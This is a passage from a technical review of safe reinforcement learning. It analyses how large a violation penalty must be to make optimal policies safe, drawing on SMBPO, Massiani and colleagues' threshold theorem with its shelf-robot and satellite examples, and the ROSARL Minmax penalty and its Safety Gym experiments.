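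The other two were MBPO, which is the same model-based algorithm with C = 0, and MBPO with the alive bonus restored.

Thomas and colleagues plot return against the running total of violations rather than tabulating final figures. SMBPO achieved similar or better returns than the four model-free methods with a fraction of their violations. Part of that advantage comes from the model, since an agent that trains partly on its model's predictions needs fewer real steps and has fewer chances to fall. The comparison with MBPO isolates the penalty's effect better, because MBPO learned about as quickly but fell more often. In a further test with C fixed by hand, larger values substantially reduced violations but slowed learning.

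The comparison with the model-free methods was not entirely even. Thomas and colleagues tuned two shared safety settings for Recovery RL and then reused them for the other three, which might have done better with their own. The tuning does show what a formula for C can save, though. For Lagrangian relaxation, the chosen setting of one coefficient was 1,000 on two robots and 1 on the other two. (The small and large penalties that Yun and colleagues compared were also 1 and 1,000.)

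### What later work found

Later experiments support the main finding from 2021. Zhang and Guo ran SMBPO three times on each of the same four robots, and it again combined high returns with few violations. But their own method, which has no dynamics model, did better on Hopper and Humanoid and only slightly worse on Ant and Cheetah. An early warning of danger may therefore matter more than a full model of the robot's movements.

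Honari, Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, tested the formula's penalty without a dynamics model. They also combined it with a learned estimate of future failure that reduces the reward for risky actions before anything goes wrong. On seven tasks, including turning an egg in a robotic hand without crushing it, the combination generally did better than the penalty alone and five other methods. One likely reason is that the agent receives the penalty only after the failure.

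To account for errors in the model, Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty for the model's uncertainty to the predicted cost of each action. For small environments, they prove that a sufficiently large penalty keeps every policy safe throughout training, with high probability. In practice, a penalty that large can leave no acceptable policy, so they adjust it after each episode, raising it if the real cost was above the limit and lowering it if the cost was below.

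Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate*, compared SMBPO with seven other methods on four tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart, flying a quadrotor, and steering two kinds of robot around hazards. Model-based methods had fewer violations in training than model-free ones. Yu and colleagues' own method had the fewest, though its returns were sometimes slightly lower. It estimates a range of possible safety outcomes and switches to a backup policy when the pessimistic end of the range looks unsafe. When they turned off the backup in one navigation task and made the method more pessimistic, violations fell with little effect on return. So caution about the model need not harm learning as much as Thomas and colleagues found, at least when it stops short of assuming the worst case.

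Estimates of safety must also be cautious. SMBPO keeps two estimates of each action's total value and uses the lower one, a common guard against optimism. Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026) point out in *COP-Q* that this can still overestimate safety. Suppose one estimate is 60 for the task and −20 for safety, a total of 40, and the other is 40 for the task and −5 for safety, a total of 35. The agent uses the second because its total is lower, even though it rates the action as safer.

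Keeping violation rates very low can reduce reward. In the experiments of *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), SafeDreamer, a model-based method designed to almost eliminate violations, had very few but lost a lot of reward. On two navigation tasks with complex bodies, it stopped improving while model-free methods continued to learn. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) offer a stronger guarantee than SMBPO: with high probability, their agent satisfies the safety limit in every training episode. The agent combines a penalty for uncertainty with a policy already known to be safe, which it can always fall back on, so a designer who has no such policy cannot use the guarantee. They also tested the method on real hardware.

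### Where the assumptions fail

H must be at least the true time to failure, which the designer usually doesn't know. Thomas and colleagues set H to 10 by hand for all four robots, and Honari and colleagues did the same for all seven of their tasks. If the true time to failure is 100 and the designer sets C to 0.11, as for H = 10, an agent that earns 1 per step until it crashes gets a total of about 59. That is more than the total for any safe policy that earns less than 0.59 per step. Zhang and Guo's algorithm partly addresses this problem by raising the penalty when it observes an unsafe trajectory whose length requires a larger one, but only after a violation has happened.

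The agent must also start in a safe state. Every action from an irrecoverable state is unsafe, so no penalty can prevent the violation. A large C still gives the agent a reason to postpone it, which the car would do by braking. But the penalty is the same at any speed, so the agent has no reason to prefer a gentle collision to a violent one at the same moment.

Determinism is the most restrictive assumption. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random dynamics, which they did not test. They choose a probability p and call an action p-irrecoverable if even the most careful behaviour afterwards leaves a violation probability of at least p. Otherwise the action is p-safe. They also assume that after any p-irrecoverable action, a violation happens within H steps with probability at least q. Their argument then requires

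C > [r_max × (1 − q × γ^H) − (1 − p) × r_min] / (q × γ^H − p)

The denominator is positive only if q × γ^H is greater than p. But the appendix also states that q cannot exceed p, and γ^H is less than 1, so for rewards between 0 and 1, no non-negative C can satisfy the argument. Discounting causes this problem. As with the fast and slow policies earlier, a p-safe action that may fail at once can have a higher ρ than a p-irrecoverable one that fails late, so a larger penalty can count more against the safer action.

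The extension can work if there is a gap in risk between the two kinds of action. q cannot exceed p if some action has a risk of exactly p, but it can if every action's risk is either well below or well above p. Suppose that every action either leaves the risk of a violation below 1% if the agent behaves carefully, or leads to a violation within ten steps with a probability of at least 50%. Then p is 0.01, q is 0.5, and for rewards between 0 and 1 with γ = 0.99, C must exceed 1.24, about 12 times the deterministic figure of 0.11. A penalty this large guarantees that the agent avoids the high-risk actions, but the agent may still cause a violation.

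## A robot on a shelf and a satellite: how task rewards raise the threshold

Thomas and colleagues' formula uses only the range of the rewards. *Safe Value Functions*, by Massiani and colleagues, instead considers what the agent can earn on each side of the point of no return. Its threshold therefore depends on where the designer places the task rewards, and a better placement can reduce it from hundreds to almost zero.

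### The threshold theorem

The theorem applies to deterministic systems with bounded rewards. A state is recoverable if some policy can avoid violations from it forever. The theorem also requires an upper limit, T, on the time to failure from any irrecoverable state. Under these conditions, any penalty above a finite threshold P*, however large, makes every optimal policy that starts in a recoverable state safe and as good at the task as the best safe policy.

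The proof compares the values of states, where a state's value is the highest penalised return available from it. An optimal policy is safe if every irrecoverable state has a lower value than every recoverable one, because moving from a recoverable state to an irrecoverable one is then always a loss. In discrete time, the comparison must also include the reward for the step that makes this move. A large enough penalty always ensures that the condition holds. The violation comes within T steps, so the penalty lowers the value of every irrecoverable state by at least P × γ^T. The value of a recoverable state cannot fall below the return of the best safe policy, which never incurs the penalty.

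Above the threshold, increasing the penalty P further doesn't change the values of recoverable states, because the optimal policy from those states is safe. Irrecoverable states keep losing value as P grows, but no optimal trajectory from a recoverable state passes through them.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It compares the best irrecoverable state with the worst recoverable one, even if these are far apart and the agent never has to choose between them. A smaller penalty may therefore be enough to make every optimal policy safe.

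### The formula in discrete time

Solving the condition for the penalty gives

P* = [R_irr × (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_unsafe − R_safe) / γ − V_min] / γ^T

- R_irr is the highest reward in any irrecoverable state. The whole first term is the most that the agent can earn between crossing the point of no return and the violation.
- R_unsafe is the highest reward for an action that leaves the agent outside the safe region, and R_safe is the lowest reward for an action that keeps it inside. Their difference covers the step on which the agent crosses the border.
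- V_min is what the best safe policy earns from the worst recoverable state.
- Dividing by γ^T offsets the delay, as in the formula of Thomas and colleagues.

If all the rewards in irrecoverable states are negative, the designer has to use 0 for R_irr, because the agent can avoid further negative rewards by failing sooner.

We can check this formula against the earlier example, in which γ = 0.1 and the agent takes a reward of 1 and then fails. Here T is 0 and the first and last terms are zero, which leaves 1/0.1 = 10, as before.

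The advantage over Thomas and colleagues' formula comes from V_min. Suppose γ is 0.99, T is 100 and unsafe actions earn 1 per step. Some safe actions, such as waiting, earn nothing, but the agent can earn 0.5 per step forever from any recoverable state. V_min is then 50, and P* is about 40, compared with 173 from their formula.

### A robot that gains by falling

Massiani and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a robot that drives along a shelf. If it crosses the ledge, it falls for T time units and breaks. The robot loses 1 per unit of time on the shelf, gains 1 per unit of time while falling, and gets 0 at the far end of the shelf and after the crash. They deliberately chose bad rewards that make falling attractive.

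Time is continuous here, and the constant τ (tau) sets how quickly rewards are discounted. A reward that arrives τ time units later keeps 1/e, or about 37%, of its weight. The shelf has length L = 1, the robot's speed is v = 0.2, and τ = 1.

From the ledge, the robot needs 5 time units to reach the far end, which costs it 0.993 after discounting. A fall of 1 time unit earns 0.632, and the penalty at the end of it keeps 36.8% of its size. The robot stays on the shelf if

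−0.993 > 0.632 − 0.368 × P

and so if P exceeds about 4.4. If the fall lasts 5 time units, it earns 0.993 and the penalty keeps only 0.7% of its size, so P must exceed about 295. In general,

P* = τ × (2 − e^(−L/(vτ))) × e^(T/τ) − τ

The theorem's continuous-time formula gives exactly this result too. It compares the worst recoverable state with the best irrecoverable one, and it usually overestimates, but on the shelf these two states are next to each other. The worst recoverable position is the ledge, from which the drive to the far end is longest, and the best irrecoverable position is just beyond it, where the longest fall begins. The robot earns the maximum reward throughout the fall, as the formula assumes, so a robot at the ledge does choose between the values of these two states.

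In the same example, when the fall lasts 1 time unit, the ledge is worth −0.993 at any penalty above 4.4. But the value of the point halfway down keeps dropping as the penalty grows, from −2.6 at a penalty of 5 to −29.9 at a penalty of 50.

A robot that starts further from the ledge needs a smaller penalty. From the middle of the shelf, any penalty above 1.7 is enough. A designer who tested only from there might settle on a penalty of 2, and a robot that started near the ledge would still drive off. Even at a penalty of 4, every robot that starts within 0.31 of the ledge drives off. P* is as high as 4.4 because it must be large enough for every recoverable starting position.

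Making the robot more far-sighted lowers the threshold P* only up to a point. With τ = 0.2 and a fall of 1 time unit, P* is about 59, because discounting over the delay removes almost all of the penalty. P* drops to about 4.2 at τ = 1.5, then rises towards 6 as τ increases further. A robot that hardly discounts gives the penalty almost its full weight, but it also counts the full 5 it loses by driving along the shelf, plus the 1 it could have gained by falling.

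### Three rewards for one satellite

The second example is a simplified satellite with a thruster that pushes it towards or away from the planet. Its target is a distance of 10 with no inward or outward speed. The satellite commits a violation if its distance falls to 1, where it crashes, or reaches 15, where it loses radio contact. Massiani and colleagues divided distance and speed into a grid of 401 by 301 cells, let the satellite act once per second, set γ to 0.6, and computed the optimal values for three different task rewards.

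| Task reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 at the target distance with zero speed, otherwise 0 | any positive number |
| 1 at any distance between 9 and 11, whatever the speed | 111 |
| −1 at speeds of 2 or more, and minus the square of the thrust at all times | 136 |

With the first reward, a satellite in an irrecoverable state can never earn anything, because the target is a recoverable state and no trajectory leads from an irrecoverable state to a recoverable one. The satellite can reach the target and collect the reward from every recoverable state, so strictly speaking it needs no penalty.

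The second reward ignores speed, so a satellite collects it while crossing the band between 9 and 11, even if it is moving too fast to stop before it loses contact. The threshold is 111, far above the 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 that a policy can earn at most, because the penalty comes later and is discounted. At γ = 0.6, a penalty loses 40% of its weight with every step of delay, so after nine steps a penalty of 111 counts for only about 1.1.

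The third reward is never above 0, so it doesn't attract the satellite to dangerous states. But staying safe can mean accumulating negative rewards. A satellite that is moving fast but can still be saved has to brake, and both its speed and its thrust lower its reward. Five steps of full braking at high speed give a reward of −2 each, for a discounted total of about −4.6. A violation would end these negative rewards, so the penalty has to be larger than the loss the satellite would avoid.

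The penalties of 111 and 136 are the smallest at which every recoverable state is worth more than every irrecoverable one. A satellite that follows the optimal policy may be safe at somewhat smaller penalties.

A designer who knows nothing about the irrecoverable states can still calculate a sufficient penalty, but it may be enormous. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) proves that a penalty of r_max / (γ^n × (1 − γ)) is enough in a deterministic system with n states and no negative task rewards. This is essentially the earlier bound for finite environments, applied to the case where every transition is certain. On the satellite's grid, with the second reward, the formula gives a penalty with more than 26,000 digits.

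In their experiments, Miller and colleagues replaced n with the length of the longest possible episode. With 400 steps, γ = 0.995 and a maximum reward of 1, this gives a manageable penalty of about 1,500. Their theorem also provides a test of whether the safety requirement can be met. If the optimal policy has a negative total at this penalty, no safe policy exists.

### Where to put the task rewards

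Two kinds of task reward raise the threshold P* in the satellite example. Positive rewards in irrecoverable states increase the reward the agent can collect before a violation. Negative rewards in recoverable states reduce the return from staying safe. Positive rewards in recoverable states and negative rewards in irrecoverable states never raise P* and can lower it. Massiani and colleagues call such rewards benign.

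When a fall from the shelf lasts 5 time units, the threshold is 295, and the two bad rewards each account for about half of it. Removing the reward for falling lowers the threshold to 147. If the designer instead keeps that reward, but stops subtracting reward for time on the shelf and gives the robot 1 per time unit at the far end, the threshold drops to 146. The robot's best safe behaviour is still to drive to the far end as fast as it can. With both changes, any positive penalty is enough.

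Raising the reward everywhere has much less effect, because an agent that can no longer avoid the crash also collects the increase. If the designer adds 1 per time unit in every position before the crash, P* falls only from 295 to 294. In discrete time, a bonus of c for each step without a violation lowers the formula's threshold by c × γ / (1 − γ). For a bonus of 1, the reduction is 99 with γ = 0.99 but only 1.5 with the satellite's γ of 0.6. The reduction of 99 shows why Thomas and colleagues removed the alive bonus from their walking robots before testing the penalty.

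Designers often cannot use only benign rewards. They rarely know exactly where the safe region ends, and a reward given only at the goal may be so rare that the agent never finds it. They therefore add guidance rewards for getting closer to the goal, but an agent can also collect these when it approaches too fast to stop.

In *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, Ni, Li and colleagues (2025) derive an upper limit for the guidance reward and a lower limit for the penalty, again for deterministic systems. They tested both limits on three simulated agents that had to cover three landmarks without colliding. Their chosen guidance reward was close to the upper limit, and making it ten times larger led to more failed episodes and slower completion.

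Sometimes the task rewards the agent for going past the point of no return. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to policies kept random. In its pendulum experiment, the agent earned more the closer it held the pendulum to an angle of 40 degrees. The motor was too weak to hold the pendulum there or bring it back, and a violation occurred at 90 degrees. With a penalty of 90, the trained agents leaned the pendulum towards the target but stopped at an angle from which they could still recover.

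### Penalising the point of no return

When one irrecoverable state leads to another, Massiani and colleagues advise penalising the first. This shortens the delay, as it did for the drone that flew too far from its charger.

For the shelf, that means penalising the robot when it crosses the ledge instead of when it hits the ground. With a fall of 5 time units, the penalty has to outweigh only the 0.993 the robot earns while falling and the 0.993 it saves by not driving to the far end. A penalty of 2 is enough, whereas penalising the crash requires 295. If the episode also ended at the ledge, the robot would earn nothing from the fall, and a penalty of 1 would be enough.

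A designer who places the penalty after the point of no return loses some of the benefit, but the theorem still holds with a larger P. Placing it before that point penalises recoverable states, so the optimal policy may avoid them and earn less than the best safe policy could. On the shelf, a penalty 0.1 before the ledge would unnecessarily put a tenth of the shelf off limits.

### Slow failures near the border

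The bound on the time to failure is a strong assumption, and smooth models of motion often break it. Suppose a tipping pole's lean grows by a factor of e in each time unit, and a violation occurs when the lean reaches 1. From an initial lean of δ, this takes ln(1/δ) time units. With τ = 1, discounting reduces the penalty to δ times its size. A penalty of 1,000 counts for 1 from a lean of 0.001, and for 0.1 from a lean of 0.0001. If the agent can gain a fixed amount by letting the pole tip, no finite penalty deters it from every initial lean.

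Irrecoverable states near the border then have values almost as high as those of their recoverable neighbours. The theorem requires a gap in value at the border, so it applies only to discontinuous value functions. Massiani and colleagues leave finding a condition for continuous value functions to future work.

They argue that real failures happen faster than smooth models predict. In a common model of two-legged walking, a robot can stagger on for infinitely many steps before an unavoidable fall. Numerical studies of this and similar models suggest that a walker that can avoid falling can stop within two steps. In one model of honeybee landing, the bees slow down so steadily that they never touch the surface, but real bees land because they stretch out their legs. The argument is reasonable for falls and landings, but it means the designer must take the time limit from observation instead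 of from the model.

The satellite's equations are also smooth and break the assumption. Massiani and colleagues restored it by dividing the states into a finite grid. A finer grid would include irrecoverable states closer to the border, which take longer to fail, so the thresholds would probably be higher than 111 and 136.

In *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration*, Kim, Jang and Kim (2026) study smooth dynamics with a different penalty. It penalizes the agent for every moment outside the permitted region, in proportion to its distance from the region, up to a cap. As the penalty rate grows, the optimal values approach those of the best policy that stays inside, but at any finite rate the agent may still leave the region. They also assume that from every point on the border some action leads back inside. Their result therefore suits a limit that the agent can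 cross briefly and return from, such as the edge of a lane, better than one it can't, such as the edge of a cliff.

The theorem also doesn't cover random dynamics. Massiani and colleagues expect it to carry over if "recoverable" means that the agent can avoid a violation whatever the disturbance. If no state meets that standard, they expect penalties to make policies worse at the task. Miller and colleagues extend their formula to random transitions by dividing the penalty by the smallest probability of any n-step path, which can make the penalty even larger.

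### When a neural network estimates the values

The theorem treats the value of each state as a separate number. A neural network computes all values from the same parameters, so training it to give irrecoverable states very low values can also lower its estimates for safe states nearby. Massiani and colleagues say that their analysis does not hold in this case, and they leave open whether any finite penalty would guarantee safety.

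*Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) shows how accurate a network would have to be to separate recoverable from irrecoverable states in a simple case. The agent gets 1 for every step without a violation, and a violation ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, a recoverable state has a value of 100. If failure takes at most 10 steps, an irrecoverable state has a value of at most 9.6, so a single cut-off separates the two kinds of state if every learned value is within about 45 of the true one. If failure can take 500 steps, the permitted error shrinks to about 0.3.

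Even a generous limit is hard to meet, because it applies to every state, including those the agent seldom visits. Tan and colleagues trained a standard network to balance a pole on a moving cart, and its policy scored 493 out of a possible 500. They then checked the learned values at sampled states. To pass, a violating state had to fall below the cut-off, and a state above the cut-off had to have some action that preserved at least 90% of the margin. Only 48% of the states passed. Restricting the network's output to the range of possible values raised the share to 75%. A high score is therefore poor evidence that the network has learned where the safe region ends.

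Experiments by Miller and colleagues are consistent with this. They used the penalty from their formula to train networks that switch a simulated vehicle between an experimental controller and a safe one. In one of their five scenarios, they had to double the width of the network to get a safe policy. They also discarded every model that was unsafe in evaluation. The models they kept also stayed safe from new starting positions, partly because of the penalty and partly because of this selection.

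A larger penalty can also harm a network's performance. Ni and colleagues compared a penalty of 12.5, just above their lower limit, with penalties of 1.25 and 125. The smallest led to more collisions. The largest prevented collisions, but the agents more often failed to cover the landmarks and took longer. *CSPO* (2026) similarly warns that large penalty coefficients in deep reinforcement learning can make the training signal noisier and the policy too cautious. Massiani and colleagues expected such difficulties and suggest choosing the smallest penalty that is large enough, even though their theorem allows any larger one.

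## Gridworlds with unreliable moves: the Minmax penalty

The theorem of Massiani and colleagues assumes that the effect of every action is certain. When moves are unreliable, even the most careful agent may cause a violation, so a designer can ask only for the lowest violation probability that the environment allows. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse and colleagues give a formula for the Minmax penalty, which is meant to achieve this minimum whatever the task rewards are. With a small correction, the formula always gives a large enough penalty, but that penalty isn't the exact threshold they thought it was. Their later versions are easier to use but can fail when violations are rare.

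### Diameter and controllability

In their setting, every episode ends either at a safe goal or in an unsafe state. They don't discount rewards, so ρ is the violation probability, and a safe policy must keep it as low as possible from every state. They consider only policies that are certain to end the episode, which excludes an agent that avoids unsafe states by moving around forever.

An agent that enters an unsafe state receives −P instead of the usual reward for that move. (The earlier *ROSARL* example, with the goal two moves away, needed a penalty above 1 on top of the usual −1. Here its threshold is 2.)

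The formula uses two properties of the environment:

- The diameter, D, is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and policies.
- The controllability, C, is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to safety. For each pair of policies, we find the state from which their probabilities of a safe ending differ most. C is the smallest of these differences over all pairs.

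With rewards between r_min and r_max, a range that must include 0,

Minmax penalty = (r_max − r_min) × D / C

This is the threshold ratio in the worst case. The numerator is the most that one policy can gain over another in task return, and C is the least that a riskier policy can add to the violation probability. (C therefore plays the role of the violation-probability margin.)

### The chain-walk

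Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the formula with four states in a row: an unsafe state, the start, a middle state and the goal. Every move has a reward of −1. From the start, the action "right" leads to the middle state with probability 1 − p and to the unsafe state with probability p. The action "left" reverses these probabilities. From the middle state, either action reaches the goal with probability 1 − p; otherwise, the agent stays there and still receives the −1 reward.

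With a slip probability p of 0.25, the agent needs 1/0.75 = 1.33 moves on average from the middle state. "Right" has a task return of −0.75 × (1 + 1.33) = −1.75 and a violation probability of 0.25. "Left" has a higher task return, −0.25 × (1 + 1.33) = −0.58, because an early violation ends the negative rewards, but its violation probability is 0.75. For "right" to be optimal, P must exceed (1.75 − 0.58) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 2.33.

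The formula gives a larger number. The longest expected episode is 2 moves, C is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the rewards have a range of 1, so the Minmax penalty is 4.

| Slip probability p | C | Minmax penalty | Threshold when every move costs 1 | Threshold for the worst rewards between −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.11 | 2.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.33 | 2.83 |
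| 0.4 | 0.2 | 10 | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 100 | 2.96 | 27.5 |

C tends to zero as p approaches 0.5 because the agent's choice matters less and less. At p = 0.49, "right" is safe 51% of the time and "left" 49% of the time. The Minmax penalty therefore grows without limit, but the threshold for the original task never reaches 3 because the gain from going left shrinks along with the difference in safety. "Left" gains 1.17 in task return at p = 0.25 but only 0.53 at p = 0.4.

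With other task rewards, the gain doesn't shrink to zero. Suppose that arriving in the middle state gives a reward of −1 after "right" but 0 after "left". Near p = 0.5, "left" then gains about 0.5 however small the difference in safety, so the threshold does grow without limit. The last column of the table shows this case. The formula divides by C because a penalty that has to work for all task rewards must allow for this case. At exactly p = 0.5, both actions are equally safe, so no penalty is necessary.

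Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tried a penalty based on D alone, without C. In the chain-walk this penalty is 2, which is too small for every p between 0 and 0.5.

### Testing the proof

The proof that the penalty is large enough resembles the one for the earlier bound in finite environments. It compares an unsafe policy with a safe one from the state where their violation probabilities differ most. The penalty lowers the unsafe policy's return by at least P × C more than the safe policy's, while the unsafe policy can gain at most (r_max − r_min) × D in task return. Above the Minmax penalty, the loss exceeds the gain, so the unsafe policy cannot be optimal.

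The argument fails when two policies are equally safe from every state, because C as first defined is then zero and the formula gives no finite penalty. Such ties are common. They occur in any grid with two safe routes to the goal, and in the chain-walk, where both actions do the same thing in the middle state. Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid the problem in the chain-walk by counting only two of the four policies as relevant. Defining C as the smallest nonzero difference solves the problem in general. The proof still works because an unsafe policy always differs in safety from a safe one in at least one state.

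They also claim the converse, that with any penalty below the Minmax penalty, the optimal policy is unsafe for all task rewards. A one-step task refutes this. One action is safe and gives a reward of 1, the other causes a violation, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. D and C are both 1, so the Minmax penalty is 1. With a penalty of 0.5, the agent compares 1 with −0.5 and still chooses the safe action. The proof is wrong because it drops a sign, which turns a negative difference in violation probability into a positive one.

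Any penalty below the exact worst-case threshold fails for some task rewards, but the formula often gives a number higher than that threshold. In the chain-walk with p = 0.25, for example, the formula gives 4, but a penalty of 3 is enough for all rewards between −1 and 0.

### The revised theory

Nangue Tasse's doctoral thesis, *Towards Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Through Temporal Logics and Zero-Shot Composition* (2024), corrects the converse by redefining the Minmax penalty as the exact threshold. With a larger penalty, every optimal policy is safe for all task rewards, whereas with a smaller one, some task rewards make an unsafe policy optimal. The old formula is an upper bound on this threshold.

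The thesis also redefines C as the smallest non-zero probability of a safe ending, over all policies and starting states. This solves the problem of ties, because the new C depends on one policy at a time instead of on differences between two. But under the new definition, the part of the theorem that was sound no longer holds.

Suppose an agent can choose a safe action with zero reward or a risky one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 99% and causes a violation with probability 1%. D is 1 and the new C is 0.99, so the supposed upper bound is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. But with a penalty of P, the risky action's expected return is 0.99 − 0.01P, which stays positive until P reaches 99. With a penalty of 2, nearly twice the bound, the optimal policy always takes the risky action. The original definition gives a C of 0.01 and a penalty of 100, which is sufficient and just above the threshold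 of 99. The revised proof is wrong because it subtracts the whole penalty from the unsafe policy's return, as if a violation were certain.

In the chain-walk, the new bound can be much too low or much too high. With p = 0.49 and the worst task rewards, the bound is about 4.1, but the agent needs a penalty of 27.5. With p = 0.001, "left" ends safely once in a thousand attempts, so C is 0.001 and the bound is 2,000, although a penalty just above 2 is enough.

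A lower bound in the thesis also has a problem, because it can exceed a penalty that is large enough. It multiplies the size of the most negative reward by the longest time that a safe policy can take to reach a goal. Suppose the goal is one move away, or ten moves by a detour, and an unsafe state is one move away. If the most negative reward is −1, a penalty just above 1 is enough, since the agent can take the short route. The lower bound is 10, because it counts the detour.

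### Learning the penalty from value estimates

D and C are hard to compute, even with the right definitions. The thesis gives a method that evaluates every deterministic policy, and even a grid with nine cells and four directions has 262,144 of them.

The thesis states that computing the Minmax penalty exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large problem. It argues that computing D requires solving a longest-path problem. But this makes only the bounds hard to compute, and a number between them may still be easy to find. For one known set of task rewards, the search described earlier finds P* without D or C.

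An agent that learns from experience has no table of probabilities to search, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues use a simpler rule. Most learning algorithms already estimate the value of each state. The agent tracks the lowest and highest numbers so far among these estimates and the rewards it has observed, starting both at 0. The penalty is the highest minus the lowest. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the reward with the negative of the current penalty, then updates the policy as usual.

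In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) build their method around this rule. They note that it adds no settings to tune and works with any base algorithm, because it changes only the rewards. In the abstract, they claim that the method produces safe policies in complex control tasks, rather than the exact penalty claimed in the 2023 abstract.

The rule comes from the formula. If the agent earned r_max at every step of the longest episode, its value would be r_max × D, and if it earned r_min at every step, its value would be r_min × D. The gap between these values is the formula's numerator. The rule leaves out C. The gap between learned values is also usually smaller than the theoretical one, because the agent learns the values of reasonable policies rather than the worst possible ones.

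### What the rule loses without C

The thesis argues that the algorithm doesn't need C, because violations lower the value estimates and so raise the penalty automatically. A rough calculation shows when this works. Suppose that from the most dangerous state it visits, the agent causes a violation with probability q even when it acts as well as it can. Leaving out task rewards, that state is worth about −q × P. If the highest value is V_max, the rule sets the next penalty to V_max + q × P, which settles at

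P = V_max / (1 − q)

The penalty is about 1.01 times V_max when q = 0.01, twice V_max when q = 0.5, and ten times V_max when q = 0.9. If q = 1, as for a robot that can no longer stop before a wall, each round adds another V_max, so the penalty grows without limit.

The penalty grows when some state is very dangerous, whereas the threshold is often highest when violations are rare. The probability of a safe ending from the dangerous state is 1 − q, so the rule behaves like the thesis's revised formula and has the same weakness. In the example with a 1% risk, the agent always has the safe action, so the state's value never falls below 0. The highest value is 1, so the penalty stays at 1 however long the agent trains, but deterring the agent would take a penalty of 99.

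The thesis describes a stronger effect, in which the penalty itself enters the record of lowest rewards, so every violation adds V_max to the next penalty. In the 1% example, about a hundred violations would then deter the agent. But the published pseudocode updates that record before it substitutes the penalty, so the penalty never enters the record. The results below also fit the pseudocode better than the thesis's description.

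The records also never become less extreme, so if a neural network briefly gives one state a wildly wrong value, the penalty stays inflated for the rest of training.

### The lava gridworld

The first test is a grid of 11 cells with a goal, a lava cell and a wall to walk around. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step. With a fixed slip probability, a random move replaces the one the agent chose. The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, and explores by choosing a random action 10% of the time.

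Nangue Tasse and colleagues set the slip probability to 0.25, tried penalties from 0 to 5, and averaged the results over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes. The agent learned policies that often ended in the lava when penalties were small, and was safer but needed more steps to converge when they were large. The learned penalty fell between these extremes and gave what the researchers call a good balance between failures and learning time.

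A likely reason for the slower learning is that a large penalty changes the estimates sharply. At the learning rate used, 0.1, one fall into the lava moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards −P. With a penalty of 5, that is a drop of about 0.5 in a task where the total reward is never above 1, and the agent needs many good episodes to correct it. Learning time also varied in the chain-walk, from about 40 to 140 steps in the thesis's calculations with p = 0.4, across penalties up to 10 and move costs up to 1.

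A further test compared slip probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.5. At 0, the agent learned a penalty of 1.1, far below the theoretical bound of 9.9, and took the short path past the lava. That penalty is just the difference between the best reward, 1, and the worst, −0.1. The agent must have walked into the lava many times while exploring, so the penalty evidently didn't grow with each violation.

The success with reliable moves is weak evidence for the rule, because that task needs no penalty. Every direct route to the goal takes at most nine moves, so reaching it is worth at least 0.1 from anywhere, which is better than entering the lava even if the lava had a reward of 0.

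In the more informative slippery versions, the learned penalty rose with the slip probability but stayed below 3, and the agent switched to the longer path on the other side of the wall. Failures still became more common because the agent starts next to the lava, and a random move from there enters it one time in four. With a slip probability of 0.5, the first move alone ends in the lava 12.5% of the time, whatever the agent chooses. Because violations are frequent in this grid, the test doesn't cover the cases where the missing C matters most.

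### Robots among hazards

The larger tests use Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. In PointGoal1, a small robot drives to a goal among several hazards, and the goal moves each time the robot reaches it. Nangue Tasse and colleagues made the task harder by ending the episode, with a reward of −1, as soon as the robot touched a hazard. Otherwise an episode lasted 1,000 steps.

They added their rule to TRPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each update, and compared it with three other methods over 10 runs each. These were TRPO without the rule, TRPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the weight of a safety cost during training, and CPO, which is designed to keep the expected cost below a limit at every update. They set the limit to zero, which worked best of the four values listed in the thesis (0, 1, 25 and 100).

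The three other methods earned high returns but still hit hazards often. TRPO with the learned penalty failed much less often but earned lower returns, partly because the task also rewards the robot for moving towards the goal, which favours direct, risky routes. TRPO-Lagrangian's failures are consistent with *SB-TRPO* (2025), which finds that Lagrangian methods struggle when the aim is zero violations.

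The comparison included ordinary TRPO with a fixed penalty of 1 for a collision, but not TRPO with a larger fixed penalty. The experiment therefore suggests that 1 was too small. It does not suggest that a learned penalty is better than one a designer could find with a few trials, although learning the penalty makes those trials unnecessary.

In another task, the robot has to drive around a single large pillar. Nangue Tasse added random disturbances of five different strengths to the robot's actions. The robot with the learned penalty took wider paths as the disturbances grew, and at the three highest levels it avoided the pillar but no longer reached the goal. In some runs the penalty grew into the hundreds, as we would expect if the robot sometimes approached the pillar too fast to stop. In the plots, total collisions during training reach about 1,400 for this method, 3,000 for CPO and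 8,000 for ordinary TRPO. Sauté-TRPO, another method for limiting costs, did well only without disturbances.

Giving up the goal is correct under Nangue Tasse and colleagues' definition of safety, which ranks even the smallest reduction in violation probability above any task reward. The definition also treats all violations as equally bad. They suggest multiplying the penalty by a smaller weight for less serious events, such as breaking a vase rather than hitting a baby. But a weight below 1 can bring the penalty under the threshold, and the agent may then accept the less serious event in exchange for task reward.

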